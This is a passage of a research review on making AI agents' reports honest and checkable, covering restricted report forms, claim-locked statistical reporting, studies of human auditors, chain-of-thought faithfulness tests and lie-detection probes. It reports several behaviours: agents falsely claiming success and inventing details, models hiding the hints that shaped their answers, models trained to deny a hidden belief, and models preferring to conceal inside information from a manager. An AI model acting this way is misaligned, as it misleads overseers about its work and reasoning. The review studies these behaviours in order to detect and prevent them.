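| Claimed a success without evidence | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The instruction's effect varied widely between models. It reduced false claims of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the form, no model's rate of false claims exceeded 2%.

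The two experiments' results are consistent if the important difference is whether the form lets the model report problems. Zhu and colleagues gave the model two fields for explaining what it had seen and what was missing. Usman's third format had a field that accepted only an answer. A user can impose the same restriction without a form. When the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, the three main models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of ordinary replies, compared with almost none when the request was neutral.

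So the form mainly protected against pressure from users. It might do less for agents that exaggerate without any pressure, like the ones that claimed to have read every file. The experiment also had no tasks in which the tool worked, so a model that always reported failure would have done well. The form came with its own wording and rules, so the researchers can't tell which part helped. They report no second round of scoring to check the first, and the scorers could recognize the form. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a restricted format can make a report more honest, because the models were reporting on a tool's failure and the evidence of that failure stayed the same when the format changed.

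### Locking the claims before the model writes

The forms described so far let the model decide what to enter. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) remove most of that choice with a method they call claim-locked reporting. They designed it for statistical results, where a report can give a correct number and still mislead.

The main example comes from brain scans of 248 people with obesity and 180 people of normal weight. The analysis divides the brain into 246 regions, which makes 30,135 pairs, and tests whether each pair's connection differs between the two groups. It differed for 10,041 pairs. But body mass index (BMI) defines the groups, and when the analysis also accounted for each person's exact BMI, only 8 pairs still differed. A report that mentions only the 10,041 pairs is accurate, but readers could wrongly conclude that belonging to the obese group has an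 effect separate from BMI.

Claim-locked reporting handles this in four steps:

1. A program converts the finished analysis into a list of claim records. It creates a record only if every required field points to an existing result.
2. A second program compares each record with a list of known risks. It can weaken the permitted wording or forbid the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording.
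3. A third program prints the numbers and directions straight from the records.
4. The language model writes short connecting passages around this fixed content.

The record for the brain scan result contains roughly this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence pointer | The analyses before and after adjusting for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 pairs before, 8 after, a drop of 99.9% |
| Direction | The difference disappears after adjustment |
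| Known risk | BMI both defines the groups and serves as the adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The record keeps the two numbers together, so the model can't choose to report the first without the second.

Fan and colleagues compared seven methods, all starting from the same statistical evidence. The table shows four. For the brain scans, they generated each report more than once from the same evidence and measured how much the numbers overlapped. For clinical trials, a reviewer who did not know which method had produced each report judged whether it gave the right direction, for example whether a treatment raised or lowered blood pressure.

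| Method | What the model decides | Overlap in numbers (brain scans) | Direction inverted (trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form report | Everything | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Output schema | All the content within a fixed structure | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Template | Which results to put in the slots | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Locked claims | Connecting passages | 98.5% | 0% |

The schema did almost nothing to prevent inverted results. The template produced 17 inverted reports and free-form text produced 14, all about the same 30 trials, so the template's higher rate isn't good evidence that templates are harmful. The schema's low overlap doesn't generalize to the much shorter trial reports, where overlap was 90.0% with the schema and 74.7% without it.

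Locked claims produced no inversions largely because a program copied the correct direction from the trial dataset into the report. This result shows that the copying worked, not that the method can identify what a trial found. The other methods' results may be more informative. According to the paper, they used the same evidence record, which included the correct direction, yet most still reversed it in roughly one report in ten. The exception was a method that made the model cite blocks of evidence, which reversed the direction in 5.6% of reports.

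A high overlap in numbers is also unsurprising when a program prints them, but a test of the separate parts showed that most of the gain in consistency came from settling the claims in advance. When the model received the claim records but wrote the numbers itself, the overlap was 85.0%, compared with 61.1% for the template, even though a program printed the template's numbers. Having a program print the numbers from the records raised the overlap to 98.0%. Adding the risk checks barely changed the overlap but reduced strongly worded sentences without a qualification from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

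The researchers also found that automatic factuality scores could rank a wrong report above a correct one. FActScore breaks a text into small statements and checks whether a source supports each one. It gave 1.00 to a free-form report that had reversed the result of a drug trial, because the report reused numbers from the source. It gave 0.00 to a locked report that correctly described an increase from 2.77 to 5.76. The average FActScore was 0.55 for locked reports and 0.84 for free-form reports. SelfCheckGPT, which measures whether repeated outputs agree, ranked the locked reports highest, but reports can agree and all be wrong. If direction had its own field, a program could compare it with the source without using either score.

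Locked claims can't correct a bad analysis, and someone has to write a new claim builder for each type of work. A coding agent's test results would suit the method. A program could read the test output and create one record for 41 passes and 2 skips, so the agent couldn't report the passes without the skips. It would be much harder to write a program that covers remarks such as "the retry loop may also save orders twice".

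### How quickly and accurately people audit

A more honest report doesn't help auditors much if they can't check it. Few studies have timed people while they check AI output. To answer the question directly, a study would give auditors an agent's account of its work in free prose, controlled English and a form. None of the studies below did this, and most changed the evidence or explanation that came with an answer.

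An early example is *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about basketball games from tables of statistics. To report a player's points, the model wrote the name of the field that held them instead of the number, and a program inserted the value. Readers could move the cursor over the number to see where it came from. In a sample of games, over 99% of these references were to the right field.

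The researchers then asked 60 people to look for errors in four summaries each, two with visible references and two without. The researchers had put an error in some summaries by swapping one number for a similar one from another field. With the references, people decided 20% faster and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at telling whether a summary contained an error. The researchers warn that a reference can be correct while the words around it are wrong, as in "only 30 points" for a player's best game.

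Later work found that evidence links can make people less careful. In *HoT* (2025), models highlighted the facts in a question and the parts of their answer that used them, and 63 students judged answers with or without the highlights. With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 and accepted more of the correct answers, but they caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.2% without highlights. The highlights seem to have made wrong answers look well supported.

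In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to auditing a form. Their 162 participants checked fields that an AI system had filled in from news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the entries were wrong. Each participant could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had picked out, or an explanation by another AI model, which the researchers had prompted to justify the entry.

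| Evidence for each entry | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the averages in the other columns, assuming that exactly 30% of entries were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the AI explanation caught significantly fewer wrong entries than either other group. They did well overall only because most entries were correct. The passages saved time without this drop in wrong entries caught, although the full article may be better for entries that summarize several parts of a text. An auditor should therefore read the record an agent points to before reading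 the agent's explanation of it.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to math problems as plain text, interactive text, lines that resembled program code, or a diagram. The interactive versions had features such as color-coded numbers and a problem summary.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
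|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The code-like version is the closest of these to a restricted language, and students did significantly better with it than with plain text. But they did almost as well with interactive text, and their performance did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. Layout may therefore have mattered more than the restricted notation. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took.

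The accuracy scores in the first column can mislead, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error and a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The share of students who found the faulty step is a better measure. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a reporting mistake.

Studies of agents' logs are smaller. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 12 people used a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the usual display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test with 12 people, one participant read and believed the agent's account that it had added three items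 to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's work faster and more accurately with a visual version of its log than with the ordinary text display. That improves the evidence an auditor uses but doesn't change the agent's report. Some other studies are too small or too subjective to support firm conclusions. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), for example, eight people rated how useful they found the evidence attached to an answer.

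Better information also doesn't guarantee that people act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that divides an AI system's answer into claims, links each to evidence in scientific papers, and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the system less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text about as much. They had limited time, and some found the display cluttered. An auditor with a hundred forms to read might similarly notice several "not checked" entries and approve the work anyway, unless someone has decided in advance which entries should block approval.

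### Choosing the fields, escape values and claims

These results suggest several changes to the form for the shop's duplicate-order bug. Nobody has tested this particular design.

| Field | Who fills it in | Permitted entries |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, failed and skipped | Software, from the test output | Numbers |
| Did a test check how the program saves orders? | Agent | "yes" with the test's name, "no", "could not run" |
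| Cause of the bug | Agent | Short text with an evidence pointer, or "not established" |
| Other checks | Agent | A list with no minimum length |
| Other remarks | Agent | Free text or blank |

Required fields are safest where the evidence always exists and software can copy it. A count of skipped tests meets both conditions, but the cause of a bug may not. Fields with a short list of permitted values need the most attention, because the agent can't add a qualification in them. Developers should also avoid setting minimum lengths for lists or automatically returning a short list to the agent with only an error message. If a list seems too short, they could ask the agent whether anything is missing and say that "no" is an acceptable answer.

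**Escape values** should distinguish the reasons for a missing answer. "No" and "could not run" call for different responses from the auditor, and a single "N/A" would hide the difference. As in the disclosure games, these entries could hide bad news, so the auditor should check them against the log. Developers should test the form on tasks with and without the necessary evidence to find out whether the agent uses escape values too often or too rarely. If a model ignores escape values, software could enter "no" whenever the log contains no matching test.

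Evidence pointers need a program that follows them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim has a type and the exact location of its source. If an assistant reports that a user's savings goal is $20,000, a program compares that figure with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. In one example, the system rejected an agent's claim to have emailed a report because the system could not retrieve the cited source.

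This keeps the agent's own arguments from influencing the checker, but a checker given only the first brain scan analysis would still approve the claim about 10,041 pairs. Padding can similarly pass a test of whether the text appears in the source. About half of the extra entries that Barali and Paudel found under a minimum that software did not enforce would have passed, since phrases such as "Thanks, Alan" were in the documents. The checker must therefore also assess whether the evidence is of the right kind and whether related results change its meaning.

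The agent should not be the only one to decide which claims appear, because it could leave out an embarrassing item. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that an audit needs enough evidence for each claim and "a committed set against which omissions are visible". For the shop, the person who assigns the task could list the required checks before the agent starts. For a review of 240 files, software could take the list from the folder and mark each file the agent never opened.

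A list written in advance will miss whatever its author did not foresee, so the form keeps a box for other remarks. The agent might use it to mention that the retry loop also affects refunds. An auditor can treat this as a lead, and if the same kind of remark keeps coming up, the developer can add a field for it.

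## Does a restricted report show how the model reached its answer?

The form for the duplicate-order bug has a field for the cause. Suppose the agent enters the retry loop and cites a log entry that confirms it. The entry is true, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the retry loop. Perhaps the developer's request included the words "I think it's the retry loop", and the agent would have entered any cause the developer suggested.

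An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be true without being faithful, as with the retry loop. A faithful explanation can also describe bad reasoning. Someone who has confirmed the cause of this bug may not care why the agent suspected it, but auditors can't confirm every claim. An agent that adopts the developer's guesses will be wrong whenever the developer is, and a faithful explanation would warn auditors that the agent was relying on those guesses.

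### How researchers test faithfulness

No log records a model's real reasons, so researchers change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together.

Researchers can plant a hint, such as a user's remark in favor of a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found models justifying answers biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias. In another version of the test, making "A" the correct answer to every example in the prompt lowered accuracy on new questions by 4.7 percentage points.

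Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or added a mistake to it, then had the model answer. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests the model had not relied on the text. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that larger models tended to be less faithful by this measure. This may be because they can answer more questions without writing out the steps.

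Neither test can prove that an explanation is faithful. Planting a hint tests for only one influence, and an edit might change the answer just by confusing the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses the second problem by using edits that should lead to one particular new answer and counting only switches to that answer.

Researchers hoped that the private reasoning many current models write before they answer would be more revealing. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints for two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, and that for some kinds of hint they were faithful as little as 25% of the time.

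Newer measurements show that models can acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but rarely mention it in their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These three models had the widest gaps, but an auditor who received only their answers would have missed nearly every admission. The models may have left out the hint because nobody asked about it. A form could ask whether anything in the request had suggested the answer, but a model could still falsely enter "no".

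Free-text explanations are also hard to score. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to decide whether a model had acknowledged a hint. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by the other, and the results differed most for hints that gave the user's own opinion. A yes-or-no field would remove this discrepancy about what the model said, though it wouldn't make the entry faithful.

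### Splitting a question into parts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a required structure makes reasoning more faithful. They used a model closely related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

1. It reasoned freely, step by step.
2. It wrote smaller questions, such as when each band formed, and answered them in one continuous text.
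3. It wrote smaller questions, and the researchers put each one to the model in a fresh conversation that did not include the original question. The model then received the list of answers and chose its final answer.

| Measure | Free reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
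| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Planted mistakes changed three times as many answers with the subquestion format, so the format made the model rely more on its written reasoning. But it also made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning. When the model answered without writing any reasoning, the suggestion lowered its score by only 16.6 points.

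Radhakrishnan and colleagues average their measures and rate the subquestion format as more faithful overall than free reasoning. That ranking depends on weighting the measures equally. An auditor who mainly worries about agents agreeing with their users would rank free reasoning higher.

Answering the subquestions separately helped on both tests. The model could not use the user's suggestion when it looked up the year Paramore formed, because the suggestion was not in that conversation. The protection therefore came from restricting what the model read rather than from the format alone. The suggestion could still influence the choice of subquestions and the final answer, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

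The separation lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. The experiment used a single model from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current agents. But a developer could apply the same idea to the shop's bug by giving a second agent the code and error log without the remark about the retry loop. If the second agent also identifies the retry loop as the cause, the first agent's diagnosis probably didn't depend on the remark.

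### Letting a program compute the answer

Lyu and colleagues went further by having separate software compute the final answer. Their model translates a question into short English comments and a program, which the software then runs. If 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive, the program adds 3 and 2, and the software prints 5. The program shows exactly how the software produced the answer. Free reasoning isn't guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. In one example Lyu and colleagues found, the model's final answer didn't appear anywhere in its reasoning.

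This also improved accuracy on most of their tests. The accuracy of OpenAI's Codex rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on the GSM8K math problems and from 48.5% to 58.9% on questions about family relationships. It fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, a set of general knowledge questions, partly because Codex often made syntax errors in the logic language it had to use for those questions.

A program can be a faithful explanation of an answer and still contain a mistake. Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the program doesn't show how the model produced the translation.

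This gap matters more now that models reason at length before writing a program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three such models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models did at least some of the solving in their reasoning anyway, and they usually reached a complete answer before writing the program.

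Most of the programs then worked out the answer again from scratch. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 of these simply printed it. For a meeting, such a program could look like this:

```
print("Tuesday, 10:00 to 10:30")
```

This line faithfully explains why the program printed "Tuesday", but not why the model chose Tuesday. Checking the output doesn't reveal the problem when the model's answer is correct. All 26 printed answers that came from correct reasoning passed the check. When the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that printed its answer were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search were correct.

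Warning the models in the prompt reduced the amount of solving in their reasoning by only about a quarter. Without a warning, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 programs that printed an itinerary for visiting friends. The first version of the warning cut this to 0 and the second to 1. However, some programs still fixed part of the itinerary, such as the order of the visits. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 11 of these without a warning, 15 with the first version and 7 with the second. An auditor who searched only for printed answers could have wrongly concluded that the warnings had solved the problem.

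Hiding the details worked much better. The researchers replaced names and times with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the solving text by 97% in tests of two models on two kinds of scheduling problem, without lowering accuracy. The method works only if someone can separate the values from the problem's structure. Another language model did most of the labeling, though it usually agreed with human labels.

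A developer could apply this to the shop by having the agent write the release rule before it sees any test results. The rule might require that no tests fail and that at least one test checks how the program saves orders. Software would then apply the rule, so the agent couldn't adjust it to fit a result of 41 passes and 2 skips.

### What a field can carry besides its label

A form with named fields doesn't always limit a decision to the information in those fields, as research on concept bottleneck models shows. One of these models might use two networks to identify birds. The first scores a photograph for named concepts such as "black wings", and the second predicts the species using only those scores. A person can read the scores to see what the decision was supposedly based on.

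In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with images of handwritten digits, from which they had removed every 4 and 5. One network scored each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network had to use these scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right only half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

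The scores were probabilities that varied with how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers hadn't trained the first network to pass on this information, because they trained it before introducing the odd-or-even task.

Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

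```
I(score; answer) > I(true label; answer)
```

In the digit test, the true labels for "is a 4" and "is a 5" never changed, so the right side is zero. The scores helped predict the answer, so the left side is above zero.

Replacing the scores with "yes" or "no" reduces leakage but may not end it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as fields are added, and a form with ten fields and three permitted values for each can be filled in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different ways.

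A person reading a form would probably not notice such patterns, because exploiting them in the experiment required a trained network. The risk is greater when another model reads the form and acts on it. In that case, the auditor can't assume that the second model used each entry only for its labeled meaning.

Leakage can also be a sign that the form lacks a field. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had fields for only two. It still answered almost perfectly, because the two fields also carried information about the third concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the set of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. For example, a model that has no concept for scales may need leakage to recognize reptiles.

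Espinosa Zarlenga suggests accepting leakage as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. This is a reasonable standard for accuracy, but it doesn't give the auditor a full account of the decision. Removing the leakage wouldn't either, because a concept would still be missing. A list of permitted reasons therefore needs a value such as "other".

### Asking a model whether it lied

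The shortest report a model can give on its honesty is a "yes" or "no" to the question "did you lie?" A model that lied can also lie about this, so its answer is another claim that needs checking. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied whether the numbers inside the model can be used to detect the lie.

They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. To get models that lied in this sense, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but when she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it said it had no information about her gender. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it knew she was female and should deny it.

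The researchers' new detector prompts the model to say whether it lied in its last message. As the model answers, a small classifier called a probe reads the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at the answer word. The probe uses these numbers, not the word itself, to classify the model as lying or honest. Its training examples included models that lied and then confessed and models that lied and then denied it, so the word alone would not have identified the liars. The researchers also discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed.

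The table compares this probe with two earlier detectors. Each score is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the "yes" or "no" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Earlier probe | Activations during the original statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
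| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three did well when a prompt had told the model to lie, but much worse when the lying came from training. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained models by reading their private reasoning, but this task was easier because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, though detectors may be useful alongside other evidence.

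These scores don't measure how often the model's own "yes" or "no" was right. An auditor who receives a form with `lied: no` sees only that answer, not the model's activations. Only someone who can run the model can record them, so a developer who wants to use such a probe has to save the activations when the agent fills in the form.

### Reasons that a model makes up afterwards

Another weakness of asking a model about an earlier decision is that it may invent the answer when asked. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When the models later had to reveal their choice, their answers varied across the ten options.

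Before the later question, every run of the game contained the same text. A language model's state depends only on the text it has processed, so the secret choice could not have been 3 in one run and 7 in another. The models selected an option only when they had to name one. When the text instead stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models could keep that choice, and they gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

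Their explanations followed the same pattern. Once a choice appeared in the text, the models gave reasons that fit it. If the text had stated a reason before the choice, they gave that reason.

The argument doesn't apply to every later report. A model that writes private reasoning might pick a number there before it replies "DONE", and if that reasoning stays in the conversation, the model can look the number up. But the argument does apply to an agent that starts to suspect the retry loop early in a session and fills in the `reason` field an hour later. By then, the agent has read much more of the code and can build a good reason from evidence it found after it had decided. Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent record its suspicion and reason before it investigates. The reason then can't draw on later evidence, though it could still be unfaithful.

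Even a short factual entry may not show which answer the model rated more probable. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. The models often gave the true answer the higher probability, but software that picks among probable words can still choose the false answer. In the minority of cases where the software's settings allowed the false answer, the software chose it about a fifth of the time. As with the crashed security scan, saving the model's probabilities next to the entry would help an auditor notice the mismatch.

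The wording of a yes-or-no question can also strongly affect the answer. In a simulated stock trade, the models had to tell a manager whether they had received inside information. On average, Gemma's preference for hiding it was 33 points stronger when the manager didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. With positively worded questions, the differences were 59 and 25 points, but with negatively worded ones they were only 8 and 1. Shkolnikov takes this as evidence that the chance to mislead someone affected the models' preferences, but not that the models had independently developed a goal of deceiving people. The gap between wordings is a reason for form designers to test each question in more than one wording.

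### Reasons that an auditor can test

A reason is easier to audit if it predicts what the model would do in a slightly different situation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behavior in models and tests possible explanations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a function, `randomNum`, that takes two numbers named `max` and `min`. The model usually answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names misled the model. When the system changed them to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

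The researchers then trained some models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a particular edit would change what they had done, and others to write open-ended explanations of their behavior. The yes-or-no training worked well on new kinds of behavior and on planted hints. Training on open-ended explanations had mixed results. A model with 397 billion parameters got better at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but one with 8 billion did not. On other behavior, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident predictions that were often wrong.

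This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether restricted explanations are more reliable than free ones, but it compares two kinds of training, not two formats for the same explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models used inside knowledge of how they work to give the yes-or-no answers. When they trained one model on data about a second, the first predicted the second's behavior as well as the second predicted its own. Such a prediction is useful to an auditor because someone can make the edit and check whether it was right.

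The shop's form could replace its open `reason` field with entries that an auditor can check in this way:

| Entry | How to produce it | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for release? | Software applies a rule to the other entries | Exactly how the verdict follows from the entries | Whether the entries are true |
| First suspicion and reason | The agent writes it before investigating | That the reason came before the evidence | Whether it was the real reason |
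| Would the agent have blamed the retry loop without the developer's remark? | The agent answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" | Whether the answer holds up when the agent runs again without the remark | Whether something else influenced the agent |

The last entry takes the most work to check. Models vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 answers for each version of a prompt in their main tests. One of their complete investigations cost about $1 to $2, but those mostly involved single replies. Repeating an hour of an agent's work 30 times would cost far more, and the auditor would need to restore the code to its original state each time. For most reports, it will make more sense to check whether the retry loop caused the bug, and to save these tests for decisions that nobody can check directly.
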